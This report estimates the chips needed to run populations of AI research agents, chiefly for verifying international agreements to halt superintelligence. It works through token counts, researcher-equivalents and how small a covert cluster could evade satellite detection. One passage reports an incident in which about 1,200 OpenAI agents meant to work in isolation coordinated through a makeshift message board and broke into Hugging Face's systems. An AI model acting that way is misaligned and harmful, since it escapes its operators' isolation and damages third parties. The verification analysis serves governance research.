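# How much inference hardware a population of AI research agents needs

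## The question, and the chain of quantities that answers it

An AI research agent is a language model that works on research problems by using a computer. It reads papers and code, writes programs, runs experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. It runs on specialized processors called accelerators, or AI chips, and an operator with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. Given how much text an agent must process to do a researcher's day of work, and how fast a chip processes text, one can convert an amount of research labor into a number of chips, or the reverse.

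Much of the interest in this calculation comes from proposals for international agreements to slow or halt advanced AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban the largest training runs, restrict research into better AI methods and require monitoring of AI chips. A later proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

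Rival states are unlikely to keep such bargains on trust. An agreement may be politically feasible only if each state can check the others, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report. Chips are an obvious thing to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure them by, for instance, operations per second, memory or the connections between devices.

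### Why the size of an undeclared cluster matters

As long as people do the research, inspectors can track the researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, at plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. Automation makes tracking researchers less effective. Scher argues that most of the work takes both human experts and computing hardware until models become good enough at AI research, after which "only compute is needed". Scher therefore ranks secret data centers as the most difficult challenge for verification.

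*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic that show the shift has begun. AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development on their own in March 2026, with no more than broad human oversight, and 26% by August. Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement around training, but they accept that AI able to automate much of AI development would also call for controls on running models, which they expect to be more invasive.

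This section asks how few chips would be enough to run a population of AI research agents. Verification proposals operate at very different scales, usually stated in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100 accelerator. Scher and colleagues suggest allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over multiple months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considered whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents,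 and judged that the information then available did not permit a conclusive answer.

If AI agents need 50,000 chips to do the research labor of a frontier lab, satellite images can help inspectors find the site. If they need only 500, the site is far too small for satellites to find reliably, and an agreement has to rely on other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory onward.

A few thousand chips could also plausibly be missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Violating US export controls, as those shipments did, is different from breaching a treaty that China has signed, but even the low estimate is 29 times the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

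### Tokens, parameters and chips

Inference means running a trained model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model consists of parameters, numbers that its developer sets through training, and the largest models have a trillion or more. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters, called active parameters, for any given token. A chip carries out roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, but the memory the model fills depends on its total parameters.

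Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chip reads the input, such as instructions, code or the log of an experiment. All of the input is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel, and its arithmetic speed usually determines how long this phase takes. During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory at every step, and with few agents to serve, the fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore compute the next tokens of many agents in one step, so that a single fetch serves them all. The server also stores results for every token in an agent's context, called the KV cache, so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again.

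An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision and has 80 gigabytes of memory. A collection of accelerators is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. This measure works well for training and prefill but can mislead for decode. A newer chip with twice the H100's arithmetic speed but only 1.5 times its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads from its memory) counts as two H100-equivalents, but it may generate only 1.5 times as many tokens.

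### The master formula

The calculation sets a daily demand for tokens against what one chip can supply in a day. Demand is the number of researcher-equivalents, each being the AI work that would replace one human researcher on normal hours, multiplied by the tokens that a researcher's day of work takes. Supply is the chip's speed multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day and by the share of the day for which the chip has a full load of work. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of chips:

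chips = (researcher-equivalents × tokens per researcher-day) ÷ (tokens per chip-second at full load × 86,400 × share of the day the chip is loaded)

Chan and colleagues use the same chain in the opposite direction. They divide the tokens that OpenAI's hardware could generate in a day by the tokens in a researcher-day and get a workforce of about 20 million researchers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator wants the labor of 1,000 researchers, each researcher-day takes 1 million output tokens, and a chip generates 500 tokens per second at full load and is loaded for half the day. Demand is 1 billion tokens a day. One chip supplies 500 × 86,400 × 0.5, or 21.6 million tokens a day, so the operator needs 47 chips. If the work actually takes ten times as many tokens and the chip is ten times slower, the operator needs about 4,630. The estimate is calculated by multiplying and dividing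 these terms, so errors that push it in the same direction compound.

Counting in "researcher-equivalents" requires a judgment about quality. A thousand copies that each run for eight hours provide a thousand agent-workdays, but they replace a thousand researchers only if each copy achieves what a person would. Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts, and that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not substitute for one genius. The formula also assumes that a capable enough model exists. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do, but the actual cost could be higher or lower.

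The number of tokens per researcher-day depends on the model and on how its operator uses it. It is higher if the model reasons at length before each action, or if the operator runs ten attempts and keeps the best. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 is the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. They allow for a factor of ten in either direction, so the chip count can vary a hundredfold from this term alone.

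Data sheets don't list tokens per chip-second, which depends on the model's active parameters, the length of the agents' contexts, the serving software and, most of all, the number of agents processed together in each step. Larger groups raise a chip's total output but slow down each agent. The full-load rate applies only when there are enough agents to fill those groups, and a chip that serves only one agent may produce a small fraction of it.

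An operator also needs enough chips to hold the model in memory, and the division does not account for this minimum. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires 13 H100s. With the invented numbers above, ten researchers' labor comes to less than half a chip, but an operator with this model would still need all 13. That is most of the 16-chip allowance in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

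The last term, the share of the day, accounts for breakdowns, maintenance and waiting. An agent that has started a six-hour experiment may have nothing to write until it ends. Its chips can serve other agents while it waits, if they have work ready, so the share depends on how well the operator schedules the work. Because the calculation uses all 86,400 seconds in a day, it spreads a researcher's eight hours of work over a full day and night. An operator who wanted the same work finished within eight hours would need three times as many chips.

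### Input, cached and output tokens

A single figure for tokens is useful only if everyone counts the same tokens, which is difficult with agents because they read the same text many times. In another invented case, an agent performs 200 actions in a day. With each action it writes 200 tokens and receives 300 tokens of results from the computer, so its context grows by 500 tokens per action and reaches 100,000 by evening. The server receives the whole context again at every action, so the day's inputs total about 10 million tokens, though only 60,000 of them are new material from the computer. The agent writes 40,000 tokens. One observer could correctly report 10 million tokens for the day and another 40,000, a difference of 250 times.

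The three kinds of token also take different amounts of chip time. Suppose a chip writes 1,000 tokens per second, reads new input at 10,000 per second and reuses cached input at 1 million per second. The agent's day then takes 40 chip-seconds for output, 6 for new input and 10 for cached input, 56 in all. Dividing all 10 million input tokens by the writing speed would give 10,000 chip-seconds, nearly 180 times too many. The calculation should therefore divide the number of tokens of each kind by that kind's speed, add up the chip-seconds, and only then divide by the loaded seconds in a day.

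Chan and colleagues count only generated tokens. In this example, that would omit 16 of the 56 chip-seconds, which is a tolerable error in an estimate with a hundredfold range. The omission is larger for an agent that reads large codebases and writes little.

### Running the agents, testing their ideas, training the model

The master formula gives the number of chips needed to run the agents. Discussions of the "compute" behind automated research often include two other requirements, which are calculated differently.

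One is experiment compute, the chips for the training runs and tests that the agents design. An agent can propose a new training method in minutes, but testing it may occupy other chips for days. Scher distinguishes testing research ideas from running AIs that think the ideas through and write the code when describing what a secret data center could be for. Chan and colleagues ask governments to collect data on how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Outsiders do not have those figures, and they can't tell much from a lab's total chip count about how many of its chips run research agents.

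The other is the hardware that trained the model. Training takes a fixed number of operations, so an operator with fewer chips can train for longer. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any training run above 10^24 operations would be illegal. One H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 29,000 days to perform that many, so 1,000 chips would need about a month and 16 would need about five years. Agents, by contrast, occupy their chips for as long as the research goes on and are useful from the first day.

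A covert effort, meaning an AI research program that breaches an agreement and is not declared to its inspectors, might not have to train any models. Scher writes that automating forbidden research requires unmonitored chips and the parameters of a sufficiently capable model, which someone else may already have trained. Scher and Thiergart observe that pre-training, the long first stage of training, tends to need the most hardware and is therefore the easiest stage to monitor. They expect governance to become much harder once the danger comes from running existing models.

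Estimates of how much a small covert effort could accomplish differ, and much of the disagreement concerns experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the project's calculation that a rival who secretly held the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the case for the same plan, write that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. Scher is less certain, because nobody outside the labs has established how much a shortage of chips slows frontier research. If experiments are the main constraint, a covert effort could run as many research agents as a lab and still fall behind because it lacked the chips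 to test their ideas.

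## What counts as one researcher's worth of labor

The master formula begins with a number of researcher-equivalents, but AI companies report on their agents in other units, such as hours of running time, success rates and benchmark scores. Converting those figures to researcher-equivalents requires choosing a unit of labor. Depending on the unit, the agents that assist one person can count as less than one researcher or as dozens.

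### Four units

A running copy is one instance of an agent working at a given moment. An operator needs the number of copies to work out how much memory to set aside, but this number doesn't measure how long the copies run or what they get done.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one copy, so a copy that runs day and night supplies three agent-workdays every 24 hours. An operator who wants 1,000 agent-workdays a day can run 1,000 copies for eight hours or about 333 around the clock.

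Equivalence by thinking speed compares the number of tokens an agent writes with the number a person thinks in the same time. Suppose that a person's inner speech runs at 150 words, or about 200 tokens, a minute. That comes to 96,000 tokens in eight hours. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 1.44 million in the same time, so it counts as 15 people by this measure. The calculation is easy because the operator can measure the agent's speed directly. But wrong reasoning counts as much as right reasoning, and ten pages of reasoning count as ten pages of labor even if an expert would see the conclusion at a glance.

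Equivalence by completed tasks measures the work an agent finishes by the time a person would have needed to do it. A well-known measure of this kind is the task-completion time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. The times for its 170 software and research tasks come from skilled people who knew the field but had no background on the particular task. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take such a person four hours.

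Only the last unit comes close to what "researcher-equivalent" means. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to judge whether each task succeeded and how long a human would have taken to do it.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays amount to

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The true ratio may be somewhat above 3.1, because the records cover most but not all agent use.

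The figure measures running time, added up over all the agents that run at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that it equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. That is about three running copies per researcher if the agents work only in office hours, or just over one if they run day and night. A typical researcher probably runs fewer than the average, since the heaviest users spend roughly ten times as much on tokens as the median researcher.

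At the invented speeds above, converting by thinking speed would make 3.1 agent-workdays equal to the labor of about 47 people. OpenAI's account contains no sign that output per researcher has risen that much.

Converting agent running time to human labor by counting completed tasks requires a success rate and a running time per attempt. In OpenAI's later estimate, agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. If each task would take a person three hours, an attempt yields an average of 1.4 hours of human work. An agent that needs one hour per attempt would then turn 24.8 hours of running time (3.1 agent-workdays) into 34 hours of human work, or 4.3 researcher-days. An agent that needs six hours per attempt would produce only 0.7 of a researcher-day. The same running time could therefore be worth more or less than a day's work by the person who started the agents, even before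 subtracting the time people spend setting tasks and checking the results.

### How many researchers a frontier lab employs

Public estimates of the number of human researchers to match are rough. Chan and colleagues write that frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and Scher estimated that thousands or tens of thousands of people were relevant to frontier AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track their researcher headcount and that outside groups estimate it from public sources.

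The word "researcher" also covers different jobs. OpenAI applies it to any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work, so the 3.1 figure compares agents with all of these people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* divides the research process into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Researchers in the narrow sense choose the ideas, design the experiments and interpret the results, but OpenAI's figures do not separate them from other staff in the research organization.

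A reasonable working range is 1,000 to 5,000 researcher-equivalents. The low end represents one lab's researchers in the narrow sense, and the high end represents a large research organization as a whole. Both numbers are assumptions chosen to fit "thousands", and better headcounts could replace them. A covert automated project may need more than 1,000, because its agents would also have to do much of the work of building infrastructure and fixing broken training runs. It would have no customers, though, so it could skip the work that exists to serve them.

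Both targets are measured in researchers working without AI. A lab's staff now work with agents all day, so a covert effort that supplied the labor of 1,000 unaided researchers would match the lab's headcount but produce less than the lab does now.

### How often agents finish the work

According to OpenAI's September account, the company uses an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long a person would have taken. The company excludes cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

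OpenAI published newer estimates on November 18 in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase may not be due only to better models.

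The rates also cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so 46% is probably too high for a researcher's whole job. A covert effort with few human experts could not be as selective about what it delegates. It would also have fewer people to give agents hints, so the unassisted rate is the relevant one.

Agents' success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving. A group of agents could therefore have far more labor than it needs for monitoring training runs but too little for writing inference and serving code.

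OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents add two-thirds of a researcher per remaining person. At 3.1 agent-workdays per person, one agent-workday would be worth about a fifth of a researcher-day. This figure is rough because the question was hypothetical and agent use had grown since August, but it suggests that counting each agent-workday as a researcher-day would overstate the labor several times over.

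### What faster progress at Anthropic implies

Success on separate tasks may not lead to better models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead assessed how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

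METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, scores on METR's main measure, a composite of many benchmarks, have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

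Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The METR team was not unanimous, and it said a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes around ten times as much research labor. Models become more capable through both better algorithms and larger training runs, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments stay the same, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of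 labor, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to around ten times.

The second step has the largest effect and rests on an assumption about how labor and experiments combine. If labor had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same two-to-threefold acceleration would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labor. Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that it fits informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said on average that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold.

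That is hard to reconcile with the answers at OpenAI. If agents made a whole team 12 times more productive, a researcher on it should be willing to give up about 92% of the team's headcount to keep the agents, but the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40%. The companies use different models and asked different questions, and a colleague contributes judgment as well as working hours. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

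METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Most of the measured acceleration therefore comes from people and agents working together. A covert effort that had the agents but lacked a frontier lab's experts could not expect the same gain from each copy.

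### Whether more copies can replace better researchers

If one copy is worse than a good researcher, an operator could try to make up the difference by running more copies. The argument that this would work depends on several assumptions.

The research must be divisible into pieces that copies can work on separately. Much of it is, since different agents can write different programs or test different settings, but choosing a direction is harder to divide. OpenAI's agents spend a minimal share of their output on high-level planning, and people still set the company's research priorities.

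Each copy must also have some chance of success on each piece, because running more copies of an agent that cannot do a task will not get it done. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The attempts must fail independently. If an agent has a 35% chance of success on every four-to-eight-hour task, and its attempts are independent, then five attempts produce at least one success 88% of the time. But an agent that always succeeds on 35% of the tasks and never on the others has the same average, and for that agent repeated attempts add nothing. Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share blind spots, so the benefit of repeated attempts probably lies between these two cases.

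Someone must then pick out the good attempt. This takes little labor or compute when a program either runs or crashes, or when a benchmark score rises. It takes much more when the result is an argument about why a training method works, or when the only convincing test is a large experiment. AI systems may help here too. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

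Checking matters most when tasks depend on each other. If each task has a 46% success rate, ten consecutive tasks all succeed about once in 2,400 tries without intervention. If the operator can detect each failure immediately and retry, and the attempts are independent, completing the ten tasks takes an average of about 22 task attempts in total. More copies can therefore make up for lower quality with fairly little extra compute when work is easy to divide and check. The evidence that they can do so in other research is much weaker.

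### Diminishing returns to the number of copies

Even equally good researchers get in one another's way. Two teams may pursue the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's results. A common way to model this is to raise the number of researchers working at the same time, N, to a power:

effective labor = N^λ

If λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the useful work, but if λ is below 1, each additional researcher adds less than the one before. At λ = 0.5, 1,000 researchers accomplish 32 times as much as one person, and at λ = 0.8, 251 times as much. These two values are illustrative, and the table shows how much the results depend on the true value of λ.

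| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective labor from 10 times as many copies | 3.2 times | 6.3 times |
| Effective labor from 100 times as many copies | 10 times | 40 times |
| Copies needed to double effective labor | 4 times as many | 2.4 times as many |
| Copies needed for 10 times the effective labor | 100 times as many | 18 times as many |

Some comparisons do not depend on the exponent λ. If copies are as good as people and duplicate one another's work to the same extent, 1,000 copies match 1,000 researchers whatever λ is, because the same losses apply to both groups. If each copy instead completes half as many tasks as a person, to the same standard, two copies replace one researcher, again whatever λ is.

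If the copies' work is less valuable, for example because their ideas are worse, the number of copies needed to compensate depends on λ. If everything the population produces is worth half as much, the operator has to double effective labor, which takes four times as many copies at λ = 0.5 and 2.4 times as many at λ = 0.8. If the work is worth a tenth as much, it takes 100 times as many copies at λ = 0.5 and 18 times as many at λ = 0.8.

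The exponent might also be lower for copies than for people, since a thousand agents with identical training may think of the same idea first. Suppose λ is 0.8 for people and 0.5 for copies. A staff of 1,000 people then has an effective labor of about 251, and the operator would need about 63,000 copies to match it. This case is extreme because an operator can assign different problems to different copies, but it shows that a chip estimate based on headcount alone can be far too low.

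Cotra's square root looks like λ = 0.5 but has a different cause. It reflects a fixed supply of chips for experiments, which would limit the gains from extra labor even if researchers never duplicated each other's work. When both effects apply, they compound. If λ is 0.8 and labor and experiments are equally important, ten times as many copies would speed up algorithmic progress only 2.5 times.

### Longer hours, higher speed and shared knowledge

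A count of copies leaves out advantages that AI agents have over human researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that they could work around the clock and much faster.

Longer hours help because fewer copies can supply the same total running time. An operator can get 1,000 agent-workdays from 1,000 copies in eight hours or from 333 copies in 24. Running fewer copies at a time reduces duplication, and each copy can build on what it finished earlier in the day. In the model, the smaller group achieves 1.7 times as much as the larger one at λ = 0.5 and 1.2 times as much at λ = 0.8. The master formula already includes the saving in chips from working at night, so dividing the number of chips by three again would count it twice.

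Higher speed has the same effect on a larger scale. Cotra writes that a tenfold increase in labor is closer to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside than to ten people replacing each researcher, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people. In the model, 100 copies at ten times human speed achieve 3.2 times as much as 1,000 copies at human speed if λ is 0.5, and 1.6 times as much if λ is 0.8. However, faster agents need more hardware per token, because a server that writes faster for each agent produces fewer tokens in total.

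Experiments limit both advantages, because an agent that thinks ten times faster still has to wait for its training run to finish. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest runs take three months or more. The gain is greatest for work such as programming and analysis, where the agent's own speed determines how long the work takes.

The third advantage is shared knowledge. Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training, so it needs no years of education. When one copy solves a problem, an operator can give its notes to all the others. Agents can also share findings without being told to. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A break-in differs from research, but the incident makes it harder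 to assume that large groups of agents will fail to cooperate.

Sharing knowledge takes tokens. If each of 1,000 copies wrote a 2,000-token summary every day and read everyone else's, each would read about 2 million tokens a day and the group about 2 billion. The agents might then process more text to keep up with each other than to do their own research. To reduce this load, a server could process the common text once and reuse the cached results, or another agent could condense the summaries first.

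## How many tokens a day of research takes

The master formula converts researcher-equivalents into chips using the number of tokens a researcher's day of work takes. One can estimate that number from the speed of human thought, from the tokens agents use on tasks of known length, or from the tokens researchers at an AI company use. The estimates range from 240,000 to about 20 million tokens a day, counting only the tokens a model writes.

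### Human thinking speed

Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which gives 182,000 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens, in eight hours. It bases the estimate on thinking because people think far more than they say or write. The earlier example assumed inner speech at 150 words a minute and gave 96,000 tokens, so the assumed speed alone changes the result by a factor of 2.5.

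A bigger problem is that a person and a model may need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Epoch notes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. An agent fixing a program may need many more, because it writes out every command and reasons through errors that an experienced engineer would recognize at once.

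### Tasks that take a person a known time

Counting the tokens an agent uses on a real task avoids that problem. Epoch finds that on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Eight hours would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the estimate based on thinking speed. Epoch prices all of these tokens as output, which suggests they are tokens the model wrote. Epoch was unsure which method to trust and combined the two to estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers.

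Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens is the number an agent uses in a workday, based on runs of up to eight hours on the research benchmark RE-Bench. Epoch's figure is the number an agent uses to do what a person would do in eight hours, however long the agent takes. The two would match only if agents worked as fast as people and succeeded as often.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers much longer tasks. It compares human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The tokens rise with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long takes about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

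AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted power implies. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even at a power of 1.0 it should take 40 times the tokens, but the round figures increase a thousandfold. They are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many tokens a day of research takes.

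Single cases are more useful. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, or 12 million per eight hours of expert work. In an Epoch test, a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which would have taken an engineer weeks. If "weeks" means two to four, that is 50 to 100 million tokens per day of the engineer's work. AISI counts all tokens, including input, so its figures are not comparable with Epoch's 800,000 to 8 million.

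Within a narrow range of tasks, the time a task takes a human predicts token use only loosely. *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* found that human difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the number of tokens agents used, and that differences between models mattered more. The models' predictions of their own token use were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. An operator planning a research program would have to measure token use on its own tasks with its own model.

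### Why agents read far more than they write

An agent's server receives the whole context again at every action. If each action adds *a* tokens to the context, the input over *n* actions adds up to about:

total input = a × n² ÷ 2

If the invented agent from the first section takes 400 actions instead of 200, it writes twice as many tokens but reads four times as many, or 40 million. The ratio of tokens read to tokens written rises from 250 to 500.

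Token use grows more slowly once the context reaches a limit. The agent's software then shortens the history, often by replacing it with a summary, so the context stays roughly the same size for each further action. Total token use then rises in proportion to the number of actions, but each action still involves tens of thousands of tokens.

Real usage looks much like the invented case. *State of AI coding spend* analyzed $2.3 million of usage by 800 developers. Of all tokens, 94.8% were input read from the cache, 4.2% were new input written to the cache, 0.8% were other new input, and 0.2% were output. The agents reread about 406 tokens from the cache for each token they wrote.

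One unusually large bill shows how many tokens a typical request uses. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. Each agent therefore made about 2,500 requests a day, averaging 79,000 tokens per request, for a total of about 200 million tokens a day.

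If Steinberger's agents had the same mix of tokens as the 800 developers, each request produced only about 185 tokens of output, and an agent running nonstop would have written about 470,000 tokens in 24 hours. This is close to the RE-Bench figure, although that figure covers at most eight hours of running time.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI publishes the value of its researchers' agent use at the API prices it charges outside customers. In its September report, the median researcher used more than $600 a day in mid-August, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the November update that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. These researchers may be a smaller group than the top tenth, so the $23,000 figure does not show that use at the 90th percentile tripled.

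Tunguz puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so it rose about 40-fold in under five months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending has recently doubled roughly every month, based on breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at some date. Monthly doubling cannot last long, since a year of it would raise the median to about $2.5 million a day per researcher.

Converting dollars to tokens requires a price for each kind of token. Vaughan, in *Token economics and the ROI of coding agents*, lists $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026. Suppose that cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price and that storing new input in the cache costs 1.25 times as much. With the token mix of the 800 developers, $600 then buys about 720 million tokens:

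| Kind of token | Share of all tokens | Price per million | Tokens for $600 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 94.8% | $0.50 | 681 million | $341 |
| New input stored in the cache | 4.2% | $6.25 | 30 million | $189 |
| Other new input | 0.8% | $5.00 | 5.7 million | $29 |
| Output | 0.23% | $25.00 | 1.7 million | $42 |

Output tokens account for only 7% of the bill, so dividing the full $600 by the output price would give 24 million output tokens, which is 14 times too many. On the same assumptions, $7,000 a day buys about 20 million output tokens and $23,000 buys about 64 million.

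The assumptions could easily be wrong for OpenAI. Most of the 800 developers used Anthropic's models, and output makes up a larger share of an agent's tokens when it reasons at greater length. If output made up 1% of the total, $600 would buy 5.9 million output tokens instead of 1.7 million.

Steinberger's bill from OpenAI provides a check on the price. It was $1.3 million, or $2.16 per million tokens of all kinds. Turning off Fast Mode, a setting that costs more for quicker responses, would have reduced it to about $300,000, or $0.50 per million. At the higher rate, $600 buys 280 million tokens, including 0.65 million written by the model. At the lower rate, it buys 1.2 billion, including 2.8 million written by the model. The estimate of 1.7 million written tokens lies between the two.

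These figures count the tokens one person's agents use, not the tokens needed to replace a person. By the previous section's calculation from OpenAI's survey of its researchers, the agents add the equivalent of about two-thirds of a researcher per person. Average spending is the right basis for estimating the tokens behind that gain, because a team's heaviest users contribute to its output too. The published figures imply an average of at least $940 a day per researcher. The top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 of tokens each, which adds $700 to the average, and the next 40% use at least $600 each, which adds $240. At the prices above, $940 buys 2.6 million output tokens. Dividing by two-thirds gives 3.9 million output tokens a day per researcher-equivalent.

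| Basis | Output tokens per day | What the day stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | A person's thoughts in eight hours |
| RE-Bench | 500,000 | Up to eight hours of agent running time |
| METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | Work that takes a person eight hours |
| OpenAI's median researcher, August 2026 | about 1.7 million | The agents of one person |
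| OpenAI's 90th percentile, August 2026 | about 20 million | The agents of one person |
| OpenAI's average use, adjusted for the survey | at least 3.9 million | One added researcher-equivalent |

The last row depends on a hypothetical survey question as well as the prices, so its agreement with the METR range could be partly luck.

The chips also have to read input, which for the median researcher includes about 36 million new tokens, counting those that go into the cache. At the invented chip speeds from the first section, writing the output would take less than a third of the chip time, and reading new input would take most of the rest. An estimate that counts only output would be more than three times too low.

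### What extra tokens buy

An operator can change any of these figures by telling a model to think briefly or at length, or by stopping an attempt early or letting it continue. The number of tokens in a researcher-day therefore depends partly on how much the operator gains from using more of them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this gain for one part of research: designing experiments and interpreting their results. The model under test proposes experiments in plain language, and a second AI agent, which stays the same throughout, codes and runs them. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one H100. The baseline for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by a human expert.

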